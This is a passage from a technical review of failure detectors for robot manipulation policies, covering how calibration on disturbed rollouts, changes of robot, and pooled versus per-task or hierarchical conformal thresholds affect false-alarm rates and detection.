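| Training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
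| Calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| *Alarm on every rollout* | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |

In all four tests, adding the rollouts only to the training data, to improve the scores, raised F1 more than adding them only to the calibration data, to improve the threshold. In both real-world tests, using them for both purposes gave slightly worse results than using them for training alone. For π0-FAST, F1 rose by 0.063 with training and by 0.006 with calibration, although *SAFECAST* suggests that this policy benefits more from calibration.

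Some of the training gain may come from having more failures to train on, rather than from the disturbances. For the simulated π0, the original training set had 436 successes and only 16 failures, and the disturbed rollouts added 15 more failures. None of the four versions trains on extra failures from ordinary scenes, which might have helped just as much.

The last row of the table shows a serious problem in the real π0 test. About 58% of the rollouts failed, so a detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of 0.732, well above every version of the method. No version reached 0.732 at any single α either. At a 10% target, SAFE had an F1 of 0.169, so it must have caught less than a quarter of the failures.

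Averaging over α up to 90% also gives a lot of weight to settings that nobody would use, since a 90% target allows the detector to interrupt nine in ten successful runs. The ROC-AUC in *SAFECAST* covers only the part of the curve that the chosen targets reach, so it can rise when only the calibration set changes. On the real π0 test, such a change raised it from 0.263 to 0.342. These values cannot be compared with the usual 0.5 for chance.

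### The false-alarm rates behind F1

What a user of a calibrated detector wants to know is whether a 10% target gives 10% false alarms. For the simulated π0, the answer can be worked out. *SAFECAST* reports that nearly all versions caught every failure in this test, whatever the target. If D = 1, then F1 depends only on the false-alarm rate F and the failure share π:

F = 2π(1/F1 − 1)/(1 − π).

With 860 failures in 2,406 rollouts, this gives the following approximate rates. The published partial ROC areas imply almost the same differences between targets, so assuming D is close to 1 seems sound here.

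| Disturbed rollouts added to | 10% target | 20% target | 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SAFE) | 27% | 33% | 47% |
| Training | 15% | 22% | 39% |
| Calibration | 15% | 23% | 44% |
| Both | 13% | 20% | 41% |

With ordinary calibration, the false-alarm rate was nearly three times the 10% target but slightly below the 50% target. On the unseen LIBERO-X tasks of Podolinsky and colleagues, the excess over the target grew with the target, from 6 percentage points at 10% to 29 at 50%. The patterns probably differ because disturbances leave most successful runs with typical scores and give a minority very high ones, whereas a new task seems to raise the score of nearly every successful run.

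Both remedies removed most of the excess at the 10% target, and together they brought the rate almost exactly to the 20% target. This is the most encouraging result for deliberate disturbance, although it comes from one policy in one simulator. The match is also empirical, and *SAFECAST* does not claim to restore the conformal guarantee, which would require new successes to come from the same mix of ordinary and disturbed conditions as the calibration set. Weighting the calibration rollouts to match a known mix is a separate remedy.

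Adding more variety to the training rollouts, beyond the original extra object and paraphrased instruction, generally lowered F1. The additions were three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, passive-voice instructions and instructions with a negation. F1 may have dropped partly because the number of training steps stayed the same, so the network saw each kind of rollout less often.

### The price of a wider calibration set

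Disturbed successes tend to score higher than ordinary ones, so including them raises the threshold. The earlier normal-distribution example, with successes centered on 0 and failures on 2, shows where this makes detection worse. Suppose a disturbance raises every score by 1, and the target is 10%.

| Calibration successes | Threshold | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, disturbed | Detection, ordinary | Detection, disturbed |
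|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 1.28 | 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| Half ordinary, half disturbed | 1.94 | 3% | 17% | 52% | 86% |

With the mixed set, the false-alarm rate averages 10%, as guaranteed, if half of the later successes come from disturbed scenes. The rate in disturbed scenes alone is still above the target, and the detector now misses almost half of the failures in ordinary scenes, up from a quarter.

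In *SAFECAST*, adding disturbed rollouts to the calibration set hurt detector performance mainly at strict targets. The paper's four tests allow eight comparisons of the same detector calibrated with and without these rollouts. At targets of 2% and 5%, adding them lowered F1 in seven of the eight. For the simulated π0 with the ordinary detector and a 2% target, the false-alarm rate fell from about 15% to below 10%, but the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to somewhere between 70% and 85%. At a 10% target, the same change cut false alarms from 27% to 15% with no visible loss of detection.

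Widening the calibration set did more harm on the real arm. For the π0 detector trained on disturbed rollouts, with a 10% target, it reduced F1 from 0.453 to 0.303. The detector almost certainly missed more failures, because a lower threshold could have reduced F1 that much only by setting off alarms in most successful rollouts.

Small calibration sets make this worse. The real π0 test had 14 ordinary successes for calibration and 9 disturbed ones, so at strict targets the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. Seligmann and colleagues saw the same effect with 20 successes, where a single outlier could raise the threshold so much that the detector would miss most failures. Before adding disturbed rollouts to such a set, an engineer should train the detector on similar ones, which lowers the scores of disturbed successes. The engineer should then check the detection rate in both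 ordinary and disturbed scenes.

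## Does a detector carry over to a different robot, camera setup or policy?

Models that evaluate robots from video have ranked attempts by unfamiliar robots reasonably well. It is unknown whether an alarm threshold still works on a different robot, because no published test found up to December 2026 sets a failure detector's threshold on one robot and counts its false alarms on another. Detectors that read a policy's internal features may not run at all after a change of robot.

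The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists what changes together when the robot is new, namely its shape, sensors, kinematics (how joint angles determine the position of the hand), dynamics and the way the policy's outputs become motion. Which of these changes affect a detector's alarms depends on the inputs it uses to compute its score.

### Scores from internal features

*SAFE* used separate detectors for the two robots in SimplerEnv, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, because each had its own π0 checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The published SimplerEnv figures therefore average two single-robot scores and are not evidence of transfer. The paper's stated limitations include uncertainty about how well its detectors generalize across robots.

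Two networks with the same architecture can encode the same event in different dimensions of their embeddings. The 17th number of the embedding might rise when a grasp slips in one network but change with the color of the table in the other. A detector trained on the first network would still run on the second and output a score between 0 and 1, but that score would be unrelated to whether the robot was failing.

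The number of cameras can matter too. The input to the detector by Podolinsky and colleagues includes features from both a main camera and a wrist camera, so a third of that input is missing on a robot without a wrist camera. The detector cannot run without the missing values, and replacing them with zeros gives the network an input unlike any in its training data.

### Scores that depend on steps and units

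Some scores change with the robot's control rate, even if the new robot moves exactly like the old one. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total of its network's outputs, with one output added at each control step. Suppose a robot running at 10 steps a second closes a drawer in 20 seconds, and the network outputs 0.1 at every step of a success. The score ends at 200 × 0.1 = 20, and calibration might give a constant threshold of 25. If a second robot makes the same motion in the same time at 20 steps a second, its successes end at 400 × 0.1 = 40, so every success triggers a false alarm just after 12.5 seconds.

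A constant threshold set on the faster robot could be too high to catch failures on the slower one. Multiplying each output by the step's duration solves this particular problem, because successful runs on both robots then end with a score of 2.

Scores based on planned actions can fail in more ways. The table shows what would happen to some common quantities if everything else about the motion stayed the same.

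| Difference on the new robot | Quantity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control rate doubles, and each action is a change in position | Squared difference between successive plans | Falls to a quarter |
| Positions are in millimeters instead of centimeters | Squared difference between successive plans | 100 times larger |
| A second arm moves like the first | Overall size of the planned actions | 1.4 times larger |
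| Gripper commands run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 | Gripper's part of the squared difference | 4 times larger |

In the first row, doubling the control rate halves the distance each action covers. A disagreement between two plans also halves, and its square falls to a quarter, so a detector that compares plans can miss failures. The same change can cause false alarms in a detector that adds up outputs.

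The plan-change score of Seligmann and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It uses only the planned position of the hand, which any arm can provide, so the number of joints doesn't matter. It divides the disagreement between plans by how far the hand is about to move, so units mostly cancel. But the score still depends on the control rate. Suppose two plans stay 1 cm apart, the hand moves at 10 cm a second, and the plans overlap for 10 steps. At 10 steps a second, the hand covers about 10 cm during the overlap, so the score is about 0.1. At 20 steps a second, it covers about 5 cm, and the score doubles to about 0.2.

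Comparing plans also requires plans that overlap. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so *SAFE* could not run STAC on it.

### Scores from images

A detector that uses only video does not depend on the policy's weights or action format. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could tell from video whether a finished attempt had succeeded. The test used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, with several types of robot arm and one to three camera views.

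These models still depend on what the cameras show. Navasardyan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash crop each fixed-camera recording to the region where the outcome was decided. Its balanced accuracy rose on 10 of the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, and fell on the other three. The largest gain was on SimplerEnv, from 0.693 to 0.800. Only the framing changed, since the robot, task and model were the same.

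Extra cameras do not always help. In one failed attempt to pick up grapes, the gripper appeared to be holding them in one view, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma 4, another Google model, received all three views and still judged the attempt a success.

### Four ways to change the robot or the policy

How well a detector that reads internal features is likely to carry over depends mainly on whether and how the policy's checkpoint changes. The table gives a judgment for each case because nobody has tested the cases side by side.

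| What changes | Can the detector run? | Can its ranking survive? | Can its threshold survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, new robot | Yes, if the camera inputs match | Possibly, if the policy still works | Unlikely |
| Same checkpoint, trained on both robots | Yes, if the camera inputs match | Best chance of the four | Possibly, but only a test can tell |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Usually | Depends on how much the features changed | Unlikely |
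| Different model | Usually not without retraining | No | No |

If the policy was not trained on the new robot, its input images show an unfamiliar arm and its commands may produce different motions. The policy may then fail so often that the detector has very few successful runs to interrupt by mistake. In that case, the false-alarm rate matters less than whether the robot should be running at all.

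A checkpoint trained on both robots is more promising because it processes both with the same weights, but it can still work much better on one than on the other. OpenVLA, for example, was trained on data from many robots. In SimplerEnv, its success rate averaged 34% on four Google Robot tasks under the standard visual conditions and 1% on four WidowX tasks, according to *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). At a 1% success rate, an engineer would need about 900 attempts to collect the nine successes required for a 10% false-alarm target.

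Fine-tuning keeps the size of the embeddings but can change their meaning, so the feature-distance score of Seligmann and colleagues needs a new mean and covariance after each fine-tuning. Recomputing them fixes the score with one pass through the training data and no new rollouts, but setting a new threshold still requires successful rollouts from the fine-tuned policy.

The features available to a detector differ between models. OpenVLA supplies one vector for each token it generates, while π0 supplies a grid of vectors, one for each planned step at each stage of refining the plan. Podolinsky and colleagues read layer 18 of π0.5 but layer 16 of GR00T N1.7. A detector moved to a different model would have to learn the new features from scratch.

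Action-based detectors can run in all four cases if the plans overlap and someone converts the units. Video-based detectors can run in all four without conversion, but their thresholds may no longer be well calibrated, for example because a slower policy's successes look like stalled attempts.

### Tests on unfamiliar robots

The most direct tests involve robot value models, which estimate from video and an instruction how well a task is going. A low value can serve as a sign of failure. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks that changes the robot separately from the environment. In simulation, the robot changes from the standard ARX to an unfamiliar pair of UR5e arms. In the real world, it changes from an AgiBot Genie02 to a pair of ARX arms. The models are not adapted further to the new robot.

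The benchmark measures success detection by comparing each successful attempt with each failed attempt at the same task on the same robot, and counting how often the success has the higher final value. This is essentially a ROC-AUC for each task, so it cannot show whether a threshold set on the ARX would work on the UR5e arms.

Liu and colleagues report that models often distinguish successes from failures well but misjudge finer points, such as whether a correction worked, and that these weaknesses persist on the unfamiliar robots. People steered the robots in all the recordings, including the failed ones, so a policy that freezes or shakes on a new arm may look quite different from the recorded failures.

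*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a value model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. It then tested the model on 976 new recordings of six embodiments, one of them human hands, three of which were absent from the training data. The model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts had a Kendall's τ of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if ties count as half. The best competing model reached 0.50, or 75%. These figures combine familiar and unfamiliar embodiments, so they do not show how much accuracy the model lost on the unfamiliar ones.

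Results in the same paper hint that a threshold set on one collection of robot data may not suit another. On this test set, the final scores of successes were on average 0.32 higher than those of failures. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures, the gap was only 0.14, so the average score for either successes or failures must have differed by at least 0.09 between the two collections. The robot may not be the cause, because the collections also differ in tasks and scenes.

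Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection directly, but on a type of Franka setup that was in their training data. In 100 rollouts, 70 of them failures, the model had an average F1 of 0.81. If failures count as the positives, raising an alarm on every rollout would give an F1 of 0.82 on the pooled data.

*FailBench* shows how badly a specialized detector can do on unfamiliar data. Guardian, a vision-language model fine-tuned to detect failures, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on its own WidowX data and 0.74 on its own UR5 data. On Franka rollouts from another group, it scored 0.50, which is chance. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.56, 0.58 and 0.73 on the same three sets, so fine-tuning improved accuracy on Guardian's own data but reduced it on the Franka rollouts.

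The tasks, cameras and types of failure changed along with the robot, so the change of robot may not explain the poorer results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60, 0.72 and 0.89 on three sources that all use Franka arms. The lowest score was for assembly, where success depends on small parts making contact. Navasardyan and colleagues also informally reviewed a sample of errors and found no sign that accuracy depended on the robot.

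They give one false-alarm count, but it involves no change of robot. On data from its own source, a detector called RoboFAC-7B flagged all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes, so a threshold can be useless even without a transfer.

Two other studies moved a failure model to a new robot and measured how often the policy succeeded with the model's help. *FailSafe* (2025) trained its model on a Franka and used it on an xArm 6, with a policy fine-tuned for that arm. Success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%, and success on other tasks did not fall. The model must have given some useful corrections on the new arm. It may also have interrupted many good attempts harmlessly, which would not show up in success rates.

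Yang and colleagues trained a supervisor on Google Robot data and used it on a simulated WidowX. The supervisor checks each of the policy's decisions to open or close the gripper and can suggest a correction in words, such as "move left". They describe the resulting success rates as competitive, but this test could hardly have detected a loss from switching robots, because even the supervisor trained for the WidowX added few successes. In their ablation on two WidowX tasks with 24 attempts each, it raised the number of successes from 17 to 19 on one task and from 17 to 18 on the other.

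Other papers report good results on several robots, but with a detector trained or calibrated for each. The Franka, Kinova and xArm results in earlier sections are of this kind. They show that a method works on more than one robot, but not that a detector trained or calibrated for one robot works on another.

### Rescaling by each robot's own successes

Engineers can correct known differences in units or control rate without any rollouts on the new robot. For the remaining differences, a natural idea is to measure each score relative to what is normal for that robot:

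z = (M − μ)/σ,

where M is a rollout's maximum score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum scores of successes on that robot. The detector then uses the same threshold for z everywhere.

Suppose successful runs on the old robot have a mean score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.28. The threshold is then (0.28 − 0.20)/0.05 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If successful runs on the new robot have a mean score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the equivalent threshold is 0.50 + 1.6 × 0.10 = 0.66. Raising the threshold from 0.28 to 0.66 in this way is recalibration, because it uses labelled successes from the new robot.

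This kind of recalibration needs fewer successes than ranking does because it reuses the shape of the old robot's score distribution, but it loses the conformal guarantee. If the new robot often needs a second try at a grasp, its successes may include more very high scores, which would push the false-alarm rate above the target. Even if scores are normally distributed on both robots, estimating μ and σ from only five successes gives an average false-alarm rate of about 15% when the target is 10%.

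Without the labels, the detector misses more failures. Suppose failures on the new robot have a mean score of 0.80, also with a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of all rollouts fail. Computing μ and σ from all rollouts gives about 0.65 and 0.18, which puts the threshold at 0.94. If scores are normally distributed, the detector then catches about 8% of failures, compared with 92% at the threshold of 0.66.

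## Should thresholds be pooled across tasks or set for each task?

An engineer with successful rollouts from several tasks can rank all the scores together to get one threshold (pooled calibration), or rank each task's scores separately to get one threshold per task (task-conditional calibration). Separate thresholds are better for a fixed list of tasks with about 20 or more successes each, if successful rollouts score clearly higher on some tasks than on others. Neither method guarantees anything about a task outside the calibration set. A guarantee for a new task requires many calibration tasks, drawn the same way as the new one, and a detector trained on none of them.

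### Current practice

*SAFE* pools thresholds across tasks. It computes one band for LIBERO-10 from seven tasks, one for each SimplerEnv robot from three tasks, and one for the Franka arm from ten. When tasks differ in length, the later part of a pooled time-varying band can depend on only a few of them. Only three of the 13 Franka tasks run past step 400, so if the band at each step uses only the rollouts still running, at most three tasks determine its last 100 steps.

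Xu and colleagues train a separate policy and calibrate a separate band for each task. In simulation, with the faster of their two types of policy, they used 523 to 693 successful runs to set the width of each band. On the real robot, they had only 12 to 23.

Seligmann and colleagues seem to use both per-task and pooled thresholds. In their real-robot tests, each of six tasks has its own constant threshold, set from 20 successes. For the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests, they list 100 calibration rollouts per suite, which suggests one threshold for all the tasks in a suite.

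### What a pooled average can hide

Suppose an engineer collects 100 successes from each of ten tasks. Successes have maximum scores between 0.1 and 0.3 on nine of the tasks, and between 0.5 and 0.7 on the tenth, unfolding a cloth. At a 10% target, the pooled threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is the lowest cloth score. Nearly every cloth success triggers an alarm, and no success on the other nine tasks does. The false-alarm rate averages 10% across the ten tasks, as guaranteed, but someone who bought the robot to fold laundry will see a rate close to 100%.

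Pooling can also reduce the number of failures detected. Suppose the ordinary scenes in the earlier normal-distribution example are now task A, and the disturbed scenes are task B, which is equally common and has scores that are all one point higher.

| Calibration at a 10% target | Threshold | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Detection, A | Detection, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.94 for both | 3% | 17% | 52% | 86% |
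| Separate | 1.28 for A, 2.28 for B | 10% | 10% | 76% | 76% |

Both methods average 10% false alarms, but separate thresholds catch 76% of failures, while a pooled threshold catches 69%. The gain comes entirely from the difference in score levels between the tasks. If successes scored alike on both tasks, both methods would estimate the same threshold, and the pooled estimate would be less noisy because it uses twice the data.

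### One threshold for each task

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the general theory behind separate thresholds. A rule sorts every example into a category, and the method compares a new example only with calibration examples from its own category. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. With tasks as the categories, it computes

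p = (1 + a) / (1 + n),

where n is the number of calibration successes on the same task and a is the number of those whose maximum score is at least as high as the new one. The detector raises an alarm when p is α or less. With 19 successes and α = 0.1, that happens when the new score is higher than the second-highest calibration score, so this is the ordinary rank rule applied within one task. Vovk proves that if the examples are exchangeable, the error rate within each category is at most α.

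Every detector that calibrates only on successes already uses a form of calibration by category, with the outcome as the category. Splitting by task as well makes the categories narrower.

With separate thresholds, each task's false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the mix of tasks. It stays the same even if a user asks for the hard task ten times as often as the engineer did. The target rate can also differ between tasks. Vovk gives the example of a spam filter, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through. A robot's owner might accept alarms in 20% of successful runs when it carries a kettle, but only 2% when it folds napkins, though the 2% target would require at least 49 successful runs.

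Setting a threshold for each task takes more data, because a 10% target needs nine successes on every task. *SAFE* used 20 calibration rollouts of each seen LIBERO-10 task, and OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of its attempts. That gives about 11 successes per task, enough for a 10% target but not for 5%. The tasks that most need a failure detector also take the most attempts to calibrate. If a policy succeeds at a task only one time in ten, nine successes take about 90 attempts.

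*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) explains that, in classification, the method always includes a class in its prediction set if that class has fewer calibration examples than the minimum. For a robot task, the equivalent is an infinite threshold.

Thresholds based on few successes are also noisy. Vovk shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate is no more than

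α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

He also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution. Suppose an engineer has 190 successes, 19 from each of ten tasks, and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The exact calculation gives 90% confidence that a pooled threshold's average false-alarm rate is below about 13%. The limit for a single task's own threshold is about 19%. With ten separate thresholds, there is a 58% chance that at least one task has a false-alarm rate above 20%.

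The real-robot results of Seligmann and colleagues illustrate the noise. With 20 successes and a 5% target, the exact rule sets the threshold at the highest calibration score. On a task with a toy mixer, their plan-change score ranked π0.5's rollouts well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85, compared with about 0.36 for random scores. Yet at its threshold the score caught only 17% of failures, with no false alarms. On a drawer task, the same type of score caught 50% of failures, with false alarms in 25% of successes. Chance alone would rarely produce a false-alarm rate that far above 5%, so they may have set the threshold with a less strict rule than the exact one.

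A task outside the list has no threshold, and someone has to decide which instructions count as the same task. "Put the mushroom on the plate" and "place the mushroom on the dish" could share a threshold or need two. Making the categories ever finer doesn't solve the problem. Vovk proves that if no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, a separate guarantee for each input makes prediction intervals infinitely long most of the time. By the same reasoning, a false-alarm guarantee for every exact starting image would usually require an infinite threshold. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for groups of inputs among the ways researchers have partly avoided this problem.

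### Grouping tasks with similar scores

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding et al., 2023) develops a compromise for classification between a single threshold and a separate one for each class. It groups classes that have similar score distributions and sets one threshold per group.

How well this works for robots depends on how alike the tasks in a group are. Suppose the false-alarm rates of any two tasks in a group differ by at most d at every threshold. The group's rate is an average of its tasks' rates, so no task can be more than d above it. If calibration keeps the group's rate at 10% and d is 4 percentage points, every task's rate stays at 14% or less. Splitting the ten tasks above into two groups of five would base each threshold on 95 successes instead of 19, which would cut the standard deviation of its true false-alarm rate from 6.5 points to about 3.

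If an engineer groups tasks using the same scores that set the thresholds, a task whose scores happened to be low would join the low-scoring group and get a threshold that is too low for its later successes. In Vovk's theory, the categories (here, the groups) may depend on the training data but not on the calibration data. Setting aside some successes for grouping solves this, but setting aside nine of a task's 19 successes leaves only ten for calibration.

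Grouping tasks by a property known in advance requires no rollouts. Task length is an obvious choice when the score is a running total. On the Franka arm, *SAFE* uses two tasks of 200 steps and three of 500.

A new 200-step task could use the short group's threshold. That is probably better than a threshold pooled over all tasks, but the group's guarantee covers only the tasks that were in it.

### Treating tasks as the sample

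To guarantee anything about a new task, an engineer has to assume that it is related in some way to the calibration tasks. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) explains the assumption with an example about schoolchildren. A researcher samples classrooms in a city, tests several children in each, and wants to predict the score of a child from a classroom outside the sample. Children in the same class tend to resemble each other, so the researcher learns less about the city's children by testing 20 from one classroom than 20 from different classrooms.

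Lee and colleagues' assumption of hierarchical exchangeability requires every ordering of the calibration tasks and the new task to be equally likely. The same must hold for the successful rollouts within each task.

The simplest method that uses it comes from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018). The method picks one success at random from each of the K calibration tasks and applies the ordinary rank rule to their scores. A success on the new task adds one more score, and all K + 1 scores are exchangeable. However, this method discards most of the data.

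The hierarchical conformal prediction of Lee and colleagues keeps every success but gives each task the same total weight. Let pₖ(t) be the share of task k's calibration successes with a maximum score of t or less. The threshold is the smallest t for which

[p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + p_K(t)] / (K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The method divides the sum of K terms by K + 1, which reserves a share of 1/(K + 1) for the new task, whose scores could be higher than any seen so far. Lee and colleagues prove that a success on the new task triggers an alarm with probability at most α. If no two scores tie, the probability is also at least α − 2/(K + 1).

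None of the shares can exceed 1, so the left side cannot exceed K/(K + 1). A finite threshold therefore requires α to be at least 1/(K + 1). With seven tasks, the lowest possible target is 1/8, or 12.5%, even with a thousand successes on each task. A 10% target requires at least nine tasks, just as it requires at least nine successes when the rollouts are the sample.

The next table compares the pooled and hierarchical rules at a 10% target, with 20 successes from each task. The last column shows the pooled threshold's guarantee on a new task, calculated with the theorem of Lee and colleagues.

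| Calibration tasks | Lowest target possible | Scores above the hierarchical threshold | Scores above the pooled threshold | Pooled threshold's limit on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | no finite threshold | 13 of 140 | 20.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 0 of 180 | 17 of 180 | 18.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 20 of 380 | 37 of 380 | 14.3% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 60 of 780 | 77 of 780 | 12.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 180 of 1,980 | 197 of 1,980 | 10.9% |

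With nine tasks, the hierarchical threshold is the highest score among all successful rollouts. More rollouts of the same tasks can only raise it, so the detector will miss more failures. With 99 tasks, the hierarchical and pooled rules give nearly the same threshold, and an engineer could pool without much risk.

If the assumption holds, pooling over many tasks should not cause large errors on new ones. On LIBERO-X, however, the max-conformal threshold of Podolinsky and colleagues had a 37% false-alarm rate on unseen tasks, against a target of 20%. Their new-task split has 175 seen tasks, so a shortage of tasks was not the cause. They calibrated on 66 to 90 successes per run, which is less than one per task on average. When each task supplies exactly one success, the hierarchical rule is identical to the ordinary one.

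The more likely cause is that the detector had trained on the calibration tasks, so the seen and unseen tasks were not exchangeable. Lee and colleagues avoid this by fitting the score on one set of groups and calibrating on another. Podolinsky and colleagues also deliberately chose some unseen tasks that differed from the seen ones, which breaks exchangeability too.

*SAFE* also trains and calibrates on the same tasks, so its ten seen Franka tasks don't count as ten calibration tasks in this sense. A 10% guarantee for new tasks would require nine tasks for calibration, plus separate tasks for training and for testing the detector. LIBERO-10 is too small for that, but LIBERO-X, with 218 tasks, is large enough.

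### What counts as a new task?

The sample size depends on what will be new when the robot is in use. Suppose an engineer records 50 tasks in each of three kitchens, and the robot will work in a fourth. The groups are then the kitchens, so K is 3 and the lowest possible target is 25%. LIBERO-X has hundreds of tasks, but Podolinsky and colleagues held out only eight skills. Even if all eight were used only for calibration, the lowest possible target for a ninth skill would be 11.1%.

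Laboratory tasks are also not a random sample of what people will ask a robot to do, because engineers choose tasks that are easy to reset and have clear outcomes. Drawing instructions at random from a log of real requests would give a more representative sample, although users may change what they ask for once they see what the robot can do.

Even when the assumption holds, the 10% limit applies only to the average false-alarm rate across new tasks. A detector can meet it while raising an alarm on every success in one task out of ten, if it raises no false alarms in the other nine, so the limit doesn't protect a user who needs the robot for that one task. A stricter method from Lee and colleagues, developed for repeated measurements of the same thing, limits the average of the squared error rate. If a task's false-alarm rate is F, two independent successes on it both trigger alarms with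 probability F². Keeping the average of F² at or below 0.01 means that at most 1% of new tasks can have a false-alarm rate of 100%. But a finite threshold then requires at least 99 calibration tasks instead of nine.

### Guarantees for new environments

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) also counts environments instead of time steps or images. An environment here is an arrangement of obstacles or objects, and the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. The robot attempts its task in each environment, and the whole attempt gives one data point, which records whether the failure predictor was right or wrong.

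Their guarantee uses PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a random choice among many neural networks. The engineer fixes a starting distribution over networks (the prior) and training then produces a new one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments,

error in new environments ≤ error in training environments + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)],

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. An error is either a false alarm or a missed failure.

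This guarantee holds for most individual training sets, not just on average over them as the usual conformal guarantee does. However, it needs many environments to give a tight limit. With δ set to 0.1, the square-root term adds 46 percentage points to the limit with 10 environments, 16 with 100 and 1.9 with 10,000, even if D is zero.

Farid and colleagues could meet this requirement only in simulation. They tested a drone that avoids obstacles and a Franka arm that picks up mugs. Even in real flights, the drone used computer-generated depth images, which software produced from the motion-captured positions of the drone and obstacles. They used 10,000 simulated environments for the drone's guarantee and 5,000 for the arm's, plus the same number again in each case to train the priors. For the arm, they tried three policies of differing quality.

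| Setting | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Guaranteed limit on error | Error in new simulated environments | Errors in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

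In simulation, the error was below the limit in all five settings, but by only about three percentage points. In the real trials, the middle mug policy had an error rate of 13.3%, just above its limit. Thirty trials are too few to establish a violation, and the guarantee did not formally cover the real mugs because the simulator did not generate them.

A low overall error can hide a high false-alarm rate. In the 15 real flights with hidden obstacles, the predictor made two errors, both false alarms. Only six of the flights would have succeeded without the predictor, so its false-alarm rate was 2 in 6, although its overall error rate was 13%. When failures are rare, a low overall error can also hide missed failures. In a simple case from Farid and colleagues, the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm once 87.5% of attempts succeed. They therefore also derive separate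 limits for false alarms and missed failures, and the error rates in simulation closely matched those limits.

These experiments are good evidence that a guarantee can carry over to unseen scenes if a known process generates them. But each robot has only one task: the drone has to avoid obstacles, and the arm has to lift a mug. Extending the guarantee to new instructions would take thousands of different tasks.

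### When separate thresholds win

Xu and colleagues ran a related comparison on a real two-armed robot, using different settings of the same task. In the changed settings, the robot had to fold a towel that started crumpled, with a spatula beside it, or wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or gray one. They tested one band calibrated on successful runs from the ordinary setting and another calibrated on successful runs from the changed setting.

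Most of the detectors did worse with the ordinary band, and some raised alarms in almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that successes in the changed settings scored higher because they were slower and jerkier. The ordinary band worked well in simulation, where the change was a camera moving up 10 cm during the rollout. Separate calibration therefore helped where the change affected how the robot moved in successful runs. The bands for the changed settings were calibrated on only 13 or 14 successes, too few for the 5% target, and the two sets of tests used different numbers of rollouts. Xu and colleagues also did not test a band pooled from both settings, which would probably have fallen between the two.

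Whether separate thresholds are better than a pooled one depends on how much scores differ between tasks and how many successes each task has for calibration. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread within every task, and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. With 19 successes per task, a separate threshold's true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A pooled threshold from a large calibration set produces the same variation between tasks if the tasks' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4 times the spread within a task. If the averages vary more than that, separate thresholds keep each task's rate closer to 10%. With 199 successes per task, the break-even point drops to about 0.12, so separate thresholds are better unless the tasks' average scores are nearly the same.

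An engineer can estimate both quantities from the calibration data before choosing. Tasks with too few successes can share a group threshold until more data arrive, and a few successes on a new task can help adjust a threshold borrowed from other tasks.

The choice also affects which rollouts to collect. An engineer with time to record 190 successes could record 19 on each of ten tasks and set a separate 10% threshold for each task. Recording two on each of 95 tasks would provide too few for separate thresholds, but could support a pooled threshold with a target of just over 1% for new tasks drawn the same way, as long as the detector had been trained on other tasks.

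## Can reweighting the calibration data restore the guarantee?

Reweighting can restore the guarantee when the new conditions already occurred during calibration and have only become more or less common. If an engineer calibrated the detector mostly on daytime rollouts but the robot will work mostly at night, the engineer can give the few night-time rollouts more weight. Reweighting can't restore the guarantee for an instruction that never occurred in calibration, because there are no rollouts of it to reweight.

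### Giving each rollout a weight

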